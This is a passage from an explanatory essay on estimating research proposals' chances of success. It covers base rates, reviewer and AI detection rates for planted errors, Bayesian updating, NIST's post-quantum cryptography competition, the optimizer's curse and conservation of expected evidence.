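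Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate a plan's chances partly because they give too little weight to earlier successes. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, so the fifth should look easier. Similarly, if a drug has reached the tissue, reduced swelling and proved safe in people, its developers probably understand the biology better than a skeptic assumed. People also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And they avoid probabilities close to one, so a critic can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough stages. If a cautious critic lowers the probability of each of ten stages from 95% to 85%, the overall chance falls from 60% to 20%. With twenty stages at 85%, it is 4%.

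The Trump example is weak evidence for a general fallacy, because Yudkowsky picked it after the surprise. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume success at the earlier steps, and that he knew of no other route nearly as likely as the one he had analysed. He wanted to see more examples of people using the approach, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

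Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also give an estimate that is too high, because any list of steps is incomplete, and leaving out a requirement in effect gives it a 100% chance of being met. People are also too optimistic about long chains when they judge them as a whole. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. Most preferred it to a simple bet with a 50% chance.

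The researcher can guard against both errors by merging steps that would succeed or fail together, asking what else would be true if the earlier steps had succeeded, and allowing for the chance that a step she hasn't listed will fail. If five claims each have a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59%. If she also thinks there is a 30% chance that something she hasn't listed will make the proposal fail, her estimate falls to 41%. The 30% is the hardest number to justify, and a later section discusses how to estimate it.

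### How many errors reviewers catch

The detection rate is the probability that an examination finds a fatal flaw when there is one. The closest measurements come from medical journals that planted errors in manuscripts and sent them to reviewers. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many they found.

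Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Each of three test papers contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall. Training helped little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* found one trial that measured this, in which trained reviewers detected 3.25 of nine errors on average and untrained reviewers detected 2.7.

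The error reviewers noticed most often in Schroter and colleagues' papers was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors overall. A favorable review may therefore mean only that the reviewer missed the problem.

Reviewers who catch 30% of errors on average may catch some kinds more easily than others, which makes adding a second reviewer less useful. If each reviewer had an independent 30% chance of catching each error, two would catch 51% between them. But suppose half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching each one, and no reviewer can detect the other half. One reviewer still catches 30% on average, but two catch only 42%, and even a hundred could not catch more than 50%.

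These rates may be too low for the researcher, who might spend a month on one proposal. They may also be too high, because an experimenter can plant only the kinds of error that people already know about. A proposal also gives a reviewer less to check than a finished paper does, because it has no data yet.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems now find a much larger share of planted errors than those journal reviewers did. *FLAWS* (November 2025) tested five leading models on 713 errors that each undermined a paper's main claims. The best, GPT-5, identified 39.1% of them when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. In tests published in 2026, the best systems found 70–80% of the planted errors. The tests used different papers and errors, so better models may explain only part of the increase.

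In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made subtler ones, partly by deleting important sentences. The best system, GPT-5.5, then found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times uncovered nothing new, so the gain came from combining different models. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern with papers from eight fields. Their best system found 71.6% of the errors, and different models caught noticeably different ones.

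All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For instance, Litvak had removed one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that it was missing. This is a serious weakness for judging proposals, because the fatal flaw in a proposal is often a requirement that the author never mentions.

AI reviewing systems differ widely in how many errors they find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in thirty recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They compared twelve systems, including their own, Skepthical, which uses several models, runs code to check equations and numbers, and reads the cited papers. Skepthical found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% and 81%.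 Two small models trained specifically on reviews found less than 3%. Instructions also mattered, at least for some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% of the astrophysics errors with a one-sentence request for a referee report and 37% with detailed instructions.

A reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error, so detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 704 comments. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so he could not say how many of the other comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues measured them using copies of the papers without planted errors, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most systems.

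Real mistakes may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports a test on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Google's tool found 26 of the errors (89.7%), while a single Gemini model found just over half. With so few errors, the tool's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 96%. The test also included only errors that someone had already found, so all of them were possible to find.

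Newer models have come out since these tests and may do better. Based on the tests, a researcher would do well to run a proposal through several different AI systems, with detailed instructions and a separate request to list what is missing. This costs little; Litvak paid about 30 cents per paper for the best model.

### Predicting which ideas will work

An idea can contain no mistakes and still fail because the effect is too small. Several studies have therefore asked people and AI systems to predict results directly.

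Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to judge which of two AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, had done better on a set of standard tests. They collected the pairs of ideas from conference papers, used 6,000 older pairs for training, and gave the model a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included an idea published after the model's training data ended.

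For comparison with the AI system, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in language processing. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each. The majority answer was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the AI system scored 64.4% on the same pairs. Taking the most accurate expert on each topic raised the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from their scores on the same test. The AI system's lead over the majority was only seven correct answers, and its score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 77%. The result is stronger evidence that experts find this task very hard than it is for any exact ranking of experts and machines.

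In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained for the task, chose correctly on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. Both research groups showed the model every pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore score 25% rather than the usual 50%, so GPT-5's 61.1% is further above chance than it looks.

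The small model did worse in fields outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, it scored 46%, the same as GPT-5, and the best of Mule and colleagues' other versions reached 49%. The main test was also easier because its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. A model can do well on such a test by learning which techniques succeeded in that period, but this helps less with next year's proposals.

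Some of the models also produced poor explanations for good predictions. One version that Mule and colleagues trained to explain its predictions came to produce justifications such as "more recent", even though the descriptions of the ideas contained no dates. Its track record can still count as evidence, but a reader can't check its explanations as she could check an argument about a drug dose.

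Ratings of how promising an idea seems can also be misleading. In a 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated AI-written ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea, spending more than 100 hours per project. Other experts reviewed the finished work without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the AI-written ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the AI ideas' original advantage, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The AI-written ideas evidently had weaknesses that experts missed when reading the descriptions and that appeared only when someone carried the ideas out.

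Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons from this project, each between a new, unpublished idea and the existing method it was meant to beat. The system was right in 21 of them (63.6%), which is too few to rule out luck. Someone who always picked the existing method would also do well if most of the new ideas failed.

Grant reviewers predict a project's citations and patents somewhat better than chance. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that a review score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer later patents, after allowing for the applicants' previous records and institutions. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 projects with scores in the top 20% and found that the scores distinguished poorly between more and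 less productive ones. Reviewers may be able to tell good applications from mediocre ones but not pick the best of the good ones. Neither study could include rejected applications, and a project can earn many citations even if its central idea doesn't work.

### Why choosing between two ideas is easier

A system that picks the better of two ideas 77% of the time does not have a 77% chance of picking one that will work. One idea in each pair has to win, even if both are useless in practice. If one drug has a 4% chance of approval and another has an 8% chance, a judge could correctly prefer the second while expecting it to fail.

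Comparing two ideas also removes much of the uncertainty. Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper, so both had faced the same tests under roughly the same conditions. The judge didn't have to estimate how hard the tests were, as she would when predicting whether one idea will reach a fixed standard. Wen and colleagues also dropped ties, and Mule and colleagues' model was more accurate when the two results were far apart, choosing correctly in 71% of the closest pairs and 86% of pairs with about twice the gap.

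The low base rate makes it even harder to judge whether a given proposal will work. Suppose five of a hundred proposals will work, and when the researcher compares one that will work with one that won't, she picks the right one 77% of the time. She scores all hundred and backs the ten with the highest scores. If her scores for the good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width, slightly fewer than two of the ten will work on average. That is almost four times as many as she would get by choosing at random, which would be very valuable to a funder, even though most of the proposals she backs will fail.

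### Measuring your own reliability

None of these studies measured the researcher herself. She can start by writing down, for each proposal, the probability that it will succeed, what would count as success, and a date by which she will know. Without a written record, she will be tempted to remember the successes as obvious and the failures as ones she had doubts about.

Once she knows the outcomes of enough of her forecasts, she can check her calibration as weather forecasters do. If she is well calibrated, about 60% of the proposals to which she gave about a 60% chance will have worked. The Brier score measures accuracy over all her forecasts. To calculate it, she subtracts each outcome (1 for a success and 0 for a failure) from the probability she gave, squares the differences, and averages the squares. Zero is perfect, and lower is better.

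Suppose that two of ten proposals worked, and that four people had made forecasts:

| Forecast | Average probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every proposal | 60% | 0.32 |
| 20% for every proposal | 20% | 0.16 |
| 95% for three proposals, including the two that worked, and 5% for the rest | 32% | 0.09 |
| 55% for the same three, and 5% for the rest | 20% | 0.07 |

The person who said 20% every time had the right average but could not tell the proposals apart. The last two people picked out the same three proposals, but the person who said 95% received a large scoring penalty for the proposal that failed.

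A researcher's Brier score means little unless she compares it with the score from predicting the base rate every time. In a field where 5% of proposals work, someone who always predicts 5% will score about 0.05 without reading anything. Her reading adds something only if she scores lower than that on the same proposals.

She will need a lot of forecasts, because if she gives 60% to twenty proposals and is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from eight to sixteen successes would be unsurprising. In a field with few successes and slow results, she could wait decades for a useful record. She can learn faster by also forecasting smaller questions she can answer within weeks, such as whether a pilot result will replicate, although being good at those doesn't guarantee that she is good at judging whole proposals.

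Her detection rate needs a separate test. A colleague can give her twenty old proposals from her field whose outcomes she doesn't know, twelve with a fatal flaw that was discovered later and eight that worked. If she finds the flaw in six of the twelve, her detection rate is about 50%. She can use the eight that worked to estimate how often she sees a fatal flaw where there is none. She needs both rates to work out how much finding no flaw in a proposal should raise her credence that it will work.

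## Combining the base rate with the analysis of the case

The researcher has a base rate of 5%, and she has examined the proposal without finding a fatal flaw. How much this should raise her credence depends on her detection rate, *d*, and her false-alarm rate, *f*. The false-alarm rate is the probability that she sees a fatal flaw in a proposal that would work.

A proposal that works passes her examination unless she raises a false alarm, so it passes with probability 1 − *f*. A proposal that fails passes only if she misses its flaw, which has probability 1 − *d*. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean examination, so Bayes's rule becomes

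odds after a clean examination = odds before × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)

Suppose she finds 80% of fatal flaws and never raises a false alarm. When she finds no flaw, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.2, or 5, which raises the odds that the proposal will work from 1 to 19 to 5 to 19, or 21%. Counting proposals gives the same answer. Of 1,000 proposals, 50 will work and 950 will fail. She finds the flaw in 760 of the 950 and misses it in 190. So 240 proposals pass, and 50 of those, or 21%, will work.

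Her credence has risen fourfold, but nearly four in five of the proposals that pass will still fail. The table gives the results for other detection rates, again assuming a 5% base rate and no false alarms.

| Share of fatal flaws she finds | Likelihood ratio | Chance of success after a clean examination |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 7% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 80% | 5 | 21% |
| 90% | 10 | 34% |
| 96.5% | 29 | 60% |
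| 99% | 100 | 84% |

The first row is close to what medical journals measured when they planted errors in papers. The researcher who said 60% at the start was in effect claiming to catch 96.5% of fatal flaws.

False alarms make less difference to a clean result. If she wrongly finds a flaw in 20% of good proposals, the likelihood ratio falls from 5 to 4 and her credence from 21% to 17%. They make more difference when she finds a flaw, because she then multiplies the odds by *f* / *d*. If she never raises false alarms, any flaw she finds means the proposal will fail. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the proposal still has about a 1% chance of working, so it may be worth checking the supposed flaw again if the proposal is promising.

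The detection rate has to cover every kind of failure included in the base rate. Filipova and colleagues traced about 23% of drug failures to commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes, and a reviewer may see no sign of these in a proposal. If she catches 80% of the biological failures and none of the others, her detection rate is about 62%. Finding no problems in the proposal then raises her credence that it will work only to 12%.

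### Adding a second reviewer

She can ask a colleague who also finds 80% of fatal flaws to examine the proposal. If his chance of catching a flaw is the same whether or not she missed it, he will catch 152 of the 190 bad proposals that got past her. That leaves 38 bad proposals and the 50 good ones, so a proposal that passes both examinations has a 57% chance of working. A third reviewer of the same kind would raise that chance to 87%.

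If the colleague has the same blind spots as she does, he will miss the same 190 flaws, and her credence should stay at 21% even if he sincerely agrees with her. Most pairs of reviewers share some blind spots but not all. If he catches 40% of the flaws she missed, 114 bad proposals remain and her credence rises to 30%.

So she needs to know how often the colleague catches flaws that she has already missed, because his overall detection rate can mislead her. A weaker reviewer who finds only half of all fatal flaws, but independently of her, would raise her credence to 34%. An excellent reviewer who trained in the same laboratory as she did and checks the same things she does might not raise it at all. If ten people admire a proposal after reading the same summary, she should count them as little more than one reviewer.

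### How 69 cryptographic designs fared

Cryptography is one of the few fields with a record of what reviewers found in a proposal and whether it later failed. The record comes from a competition that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran for encryption and signature systems that can resist quantum computers. NIST accepted 69 designs for the first round and published them for anyone to attack. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) records which of them attackers had broken by November 2023.

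He counted a design as broken if a published attack on its smallest version took less computation than breaking AES-128, a standard cipher that NIST had set as the minimum level of security. When the amount of computation was unclear, he counted the design as unbroken. Some breaks were total, such as the one that let attackers forge WalnutDSA signatures in under a second. Others are only theoretical, such as the attack on EMBLEM, which takes about 1/128 of the computation needed to break AES-128 but is still far beyond any computer.

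| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Odds of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) | 36 to 33 |
| Survived the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) | 36 to 12 |
| Survived, and NIST selected them | 28 | 10 (36%) | 18 to 10 |
| Survived, but NIST passed them over | 20 | 2 (10%) | 18 to 2 |

"Sound" here means only that nobody was known to have broken the design by that date.

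Surviving the first round works like a clean examination. Attackers broke 21 of the 33 unsound designs in that round, a detection rate of 64%. The false-alarm rate is zero, because a design that somebody has broken can't count as sound. The formula gives 1 / (1 − 21/33), or 2.75, which matches the rise in the table from odds of 36:33 to 36:12. Surviving a round of attack by the world's cryptographers therefore raised a design's chance of being sound from 52% to 75%. Bernstein compares this with the optimistic hypothesis that at least 90% of the survivors would be secure.

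NIST then selected from the remaining designs, keeping 18 of the 36 sound ones (50%) and 10 of the 12 unsound ones (83%). Dividing 50% by 83% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.6. Selection therefore lowered the odds that a design was sound from 3:1 to 1.8:1, or from a 75% chance to 64%, while rejection tripled the odds.

The agency's experts did not necessarily judge worse than chance. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have given more weight to speed than to security, and that faster designs tend to be less secure. If so, selection was evidence that a design was less secure, though most people would assume the opposite. He complains that NIST did not publish how it weighed the features it considered, which makes his explanation hard to test.

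Attackers may also have spent more time on the designs that NIST selected, so the rejected ones may look safer only because fewer people tried to break them. To see how much this could matter, Bernstein imagines that new attacks break six more of the 20 rejected designs and none of the selected ones. The likelihood ratio for selection would then be about 1.1, and selection would no longer look harmful. There is some evidence against this explanation, because several rejected designs closely resemble selected ones, and attacks on one often work on the other. For example, the method researchers used to attack the selected design GeMSS also worked on its rejected relatives Gui and DualModeMS.

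Some of the ten breaks were also related. Four of the selected designs relied on the same family of codes, and one paper broke all four. Another attack broke two closely related designs, LEDAkem and LEDApkc. If NIST had drawn its 28 designs at random, it would have picked at least ten of the twelve unsound ones about 4% of the time. (Bernstein's own test, which also accounts for how few survivors failed overall, puts the figure below 1%.) If each of those two groups counts as a single design, NIST picked six of eight unsound designs, which would happen by chance about 19% of the time. The 0.6 is therefore weak evidence of a real tendency, and applying it to other agencies would be a mistake. The 2.75 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a theory about how NIST chose.

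Bernstein was not a neutral observer. He helped design several entries, published attacks on at least four others, and had a long dispute with NIST over its openness, including freedom-of-information proceedings to obtain its internal documents. But readers can check his totals, because he lists the attack behind every break and states his counting rule. His interests matter more when he explains NIST's choices.

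### Breaks since 2023

One of the designs he worked on, Classic McEliece, has since run into trouble. It is based on the oldest public-key system that cryptographers still thought could resist quantum computers. A message on NIST's discussion forum, *Structural analysis of McEliece asymptotically better than generic decoding*, gave the "long, continuing, publicly documented series of failures to break the cryptosystem" as the basis for confidence in it. The international standards body ISO adopted it in June 2026, according to *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026).

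Two months later, Ghoshal, Ishai and colleagues (2026), in *Quasipolynomial Cryptanalysis of the McEliece Cryptosystem*, found a surprisingly fast way to tell McEliece public keys from random data. That alone does not break the system, but Vedenev soon proposed a way to use it to recover the secret key. Apon (2026), in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack*, objected that Vedenev had treated a set of equations as independent when experiments showed they were not. Vedenev revised the attack and reported that the objection no longer applied. Saarinen (2026) estimated that recovering a key takes less computation than NIST's reference level for all five versions of the system, although the estimate does not count moving data in and out of memory. Germany's information security agency has advised against new uses of the system, while Ivezic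 (2026), in *Classic McEliece*, stresses that no practical attack exists.

If Classic McEliece counts as broken, surviving the first round multiplied the odds of soundness by 2.6 instead of 2.75, and selection multiplied them by 0.57. The case is also relevant to independent reviewers, because the new work used ideas from private information retrieval, a different branch of cryptography. Decades of failed attacks are weaker evidence of soundness if the attackers mostly tried similar things.

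In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind lattice-based designs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones when applied to NIST's current standards. By Bernstein's rule, those designs are still unbroken. But 12 of the 28 selected designs use lattices, so a practical version of the attack could change the table considerably.

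The first-round detection rate of 64% may also be out of date. *NGCC Round 1* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI-assisted search found programming errors in entries on the first day of a new Chinese competition, and researchers broke five entries on the second. If attackers now find most fatal flaws within days, surviving the first round of a new competition is stronger evidence that an entry has no fatal flaw than it was in NIST's competition.

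### Why the best-looking proposal is probably overrated

A funder usually compares many proposals and backs the one that looks best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen proposal will tend to do worse than expected, even if the funder has no bias for or against any proposal.

*Optimizer’s curse* quotes an example in which an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth zero. Her errors average zero and have a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of one. The highest of her three estimates will still average 0.85, because by picking the highest she tends to pick the option she has overestimated most. With 30 options, according to a textbook passage in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest estimate will be too high by about two standard deviations.

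Real proposals differ in value, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates her pick by an average of 0.54. Smith and Winkler's original paper put this average at 0.22, but they corrected it (2007) after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation.

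The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the highest estimate may still be the right decision, and that the mistake is believing that estimate. A funder who believes the estimate will promise too much and may spend too much.

The cure that Smith and Winkler proposed is to pull every estimate toward the average of its class before comparing them, and to pull hardest on the least reliable ones. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

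corrected estimate = class average + *w* × (estimate − class average)

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *s* is the spread of true values within the class and *e* is the spread of the errors in the estimate. Suppose proposals in a field have an average value of 0 and a spread of 1, and a researcher estimates the value of an exciting proposal at 3. She has little to go on, so her errors have a spread of 2. The weight *w* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and the corrected estimate is 0.6.

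A duller proposal gets an estimate of only 1.5, but she has good pilot data for it and her errors have a spread of 0.5. Its weight is 0.8, so its corrected estimate is 1.2. The duller proposal is therefore more promising, though its original estimate was half as high. In any large set of proposals, the most speculative ones tend to rank highest before correction, because large errors produce extreme estimates.

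Some commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the corrected figures still depend on guesses about the class and the errors. They do, and a researcher who underestimates her errors will correct too little. But she is also guessing if she leaves her estimates uncorrected. That means setting *w* to one, which is right only if the estimates contain no error or the class gives no information about what values to expect.

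When she estimates a chance of success instead of a value, Bayes's rule already accounts for her having chosen a proposal from a large pile. If she started each of the 1,000 proposals at 5% and multiplied the odds by the right likelihood ratio, the 240 that passed have a 21% chance each, and she doesn't need to lower that figure again. But her detection rate may vary in ways she hasn't noticed. If polished writing makes her miss more flaws, the proposals that impress her most will include unusually many polished failures, and their true chance of success will be below 21%.

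### When the base rate stops mattering

A base rate is useful because belonging to a class is evidence about a proposal. It adds nothing once the researcher's analysis already contains everything that class membership could tell her. In symbols, the condition is

P(works, given the analysis and the class) = P(works, given the analysis)

She may reach this point for some causes of failure and not for others. Suppose that out of 100 past drugs for head injury, 5 worked, 50 failed because they never reached the injured tissue, and 45 failed for other reasons. If she can measure reliably that a new drug reaches the tissue, the 50 failures no longer apply to it. She has learned nothing about the other 45 failures, so she has no grounds for dropping them. That leaves 5 successes and 45 failures, or a 10% chance that the drug will work.

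A reviewer could ignore the base rate entirely only if she ruled out every cause of failure among proposals in the reference class. A machine-checked proof can do this for a mathematical claim, so how often unchecked proofs turn out to be wrong has almost no bearing on whether that claim is true.

The exemption covers only the exact claim the computer checked. News Wire's *Anthropic AI finds theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that AI models wrote machine-checked proofs for Anthropic's papers on lattices. The proofs settle the theorems, but not whether anyone will be able to use the attack against the encryption that banks and messaging services are adopting. The theorem describes how the computation required grows as certain systems get larger, whereas a bank needs to know how much is required at the size it uses. Someone forecasting a practical threat should still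 ask how often theoretical attacks have become practical ones.

Outside mathematics, strong evidence can reduce the effect of the base rate to almost nothing, but not to zero. With a likelihood ratio of 5, changing the base rate from 5% to 20% raises the probability that the proposal will work from 21% to 56%, so the choice of reference class is worth arguing about. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, the probability is above 99% either way. People who have studied a proposal in detail sometimes say that the record of similar ones has nothing to add. If they have only looked for flaws and found none, their claim implies that they miss no more than about one fatal flaw in several thousand. A later section discusses whether anyone should trust their own estimate of that rate.

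### Two ways to combine the evidence badly

Instead of using Bayes's rule, the researcher might make one forecast from the record and another from the proposal, then settle on a number between them. Suppose the record gives a 5% chance of success. For the second forecast, she sets the record aside, starts from even odds, and finds no flaw in the proposal. Because her detection rate is 80%, her odds become 5 to 1, or 83%. The average of 5% and 83% is 44%, more than twice the correct answer of 21%. The average is too high because her second forecast also relied on the assumption that half of all proposals work.

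Averaging can also make a forecast too pessimistic. If her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 100, her second forecast would be 99% and the average 52%, but the correct answer would be 84%. An equal-weight average with a 5% base rate can never be above 52.5%, however good the evidence, or below 2.5%, even if the proposal has a flaw that is certain to be fatal.

Averaging makes sense when two people have made complete forecasts from the same information and their errors partly cancel. Shrinkage is also a kind of averaging, but its weights come from the size of the errors and the spread of the class. A person who averages by feel weights each side by how convincing it seems, and may change the weights when she dislikes the answer.

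The second mistake is counting the same fact twice, which can happen with a proposal's novelty as easily as with its pilot results. Suppose 15% of all proposals in a field succeed but only 5% of the highly original ones do. A researcher uses the highly original proposals as her reference class and starts from 5%. She then lowers her estimate by the same factor again, to about 1.5%, because the idea is untested, even though the 5% already accounts for the usual risks of originality.

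Novelty can also make finding no flaw less informative, because reviewers may be worse at spotting flaws in an unfamiliar kind of proposal. If the researcher catches 80% of fatal flaws in ordinary proposals but only 50% in highly original ones, finding none in an original proposal should raise her estimate of its chance of success from 5% to about 10%, instead of to 21%. This doesn't count novelty twice, because the 5% is how often original proposals succeed, and the 50% is how often she catches a fatal flaw in one.

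## Allowing for flaws that nobody has found yet

A proposal that passes one examination will usually face others. Colleagues read it, rivals attack it, and an experiment may expose a problem that nobody had thought of. A researcher can often guess how the proposal will fare, and her confidence in it today should already reflect that guess.

Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that somebody will find a serious flaw in a proposal within a year. If they do, she will give it a 10% chance of working, since people manage to repair some serious flaws. If they don't, she will give it 50%. Her credence today should be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

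0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%

Her credence today should be below 50%, even though nobody has found a serious flaw so far. A credence of 50% would be justified only after the proposal had survived a year of scrutiny, which it has not yet had. It also contradicts her other numbers. Even if a proposal that got through the year were certain to work, a 70% chance of dropping to 10% would limit her credence today to 37%.

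### Today's credence as an average of later ones

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this rule from probability theory. A claim H can be true in two ways, with some piece of evidence E turning up or without it, so

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The left side is today's credence, and the right side is the average of the credences a person could hold after looking for E. So nobody can design an investigation that they expect, on average, to make them more confident.

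The examination in the previous section followed this rule. Before the researcher read the proposal, she gave it a 5% chance of working. There was a 24% chance that it would pass, which would raise her estimate to 21%, and a 76% chance that she would find a fatal flaw, which would lower it to zero. Weighted by their chances, those two estimates average 5%. The same holds if the proposal passes and she then asks an equally good, independent colleague to examine it. There is a 37% chance that he won't find a fatal flaw, which would raise her estimate to 57%, and a 63% chance that he will, which would lower it to zero. The weighted average is 21%, the probability she already gave it.

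Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The court took a bad life as proof of guilt, but it also took a good life as proof, since witches were supposed to pretend to be virtuous. An author makes the same mistake if he treats his critics' silence as a sign that his idea is sound and their attacks as a sign that it threatens them.

Van Fraassen proposed a similar principle, which he called Reflection, for a person's own future opinions. In its 1984 form, if you learned that your later credence in a claim would be *r*, your credence now should be *r*. It follows that your credence now should equal the probability-weighted average of the credences you might hold later. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) added a looser version for opinions too vague to state as exact numbers. It requires only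 that your current opinion lie within the range of opinions you might come to hold.

He argues for it with the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster will revise that figure overnight by following a manual, which will bring it below 20% by morning whatever data arrive. The forecaster can therefore know, before seeing any new data, that something is wrong with the evening forecast. Reviewers seldom have a manual, but some make the same mistake. A reviewer who calls almost every proposal promising when it is new and disappointing six months later should have been less impressed at the start.

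### Predictable changes of mind

The rule allows people to predict which way their credence will probably move, though they sometimes think it forbids this. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She is 99% likely to become surer, but the small chance of a very large fall in her credence balances the large chance of a small rise. In the same way, the researcher who says 22% can predict that her credence will probably fall, because there is a 70% chance that it will drop to 10%.

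People can even expect their credence in something to rise when it will probably not happen. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, she will see a sign saying so after one mile. She thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. She is also 80% sure that in a mile she will see no sign and her estimate will rise to 10%. Similarly, if a drug will probably pass its safety trial but then probably fail to help anyone, its developers can expect to become more hopeful after the trial.

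The rule does limit how far anyone can expect to move. A person should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her credence will grow *x*-fold. At 5%, for example, the researcher can have at most a one-in-four chance of ever reaching 20%, because a greater chance would by itself bring her average future credence above 5%. The limit is a useful test for people who dismiss an idea. Anyone who gives a proposal 1% has to be at least 90% sure that nothing will ever bring them to 10%. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that a pilot result will do so, then 1% is too low.

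Frequent swings are suspicious for the same reason. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a person at 20% has at most a two-in-three chance of reaching 30%, and then at most a seven-in-eight chance of falling back to 20%. The chance of going up and down ten times is therefore below half a percent. A reviewer whose estimate rises and falls like this every week is probably responding to her mood or to whichever argument she read last.

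Carlsmith found a related mistake in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. Together these implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be far more worried, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought such a change less than 50% likely in 2021. He concluded that the first number may simply have been wrong, rather than looking for evidence to justify the change after the fact.

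The researcher can use the same exercise before anything has gone wrong. She imagines a specific report from the best reviewer she knows, asks how likely it is and what she would believe after reading it, and checks that the answers average out to her current credence. If they don't, she has to change one of her estimates. Carlsmith warns against forcing new estimates to agree with old ones, because the old ones may be wrong.

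### When a later opinion is no better

The averaging rule assumes that the later opinion will come from learning something true and responding to it sensibly. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the exceptions that philosophers have proposed into six types. In one, you know you will take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms, but that is no reason to believe it now. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know you will later forget what you had for dinner, but you shouldn't doubt now that it is spaghetti.

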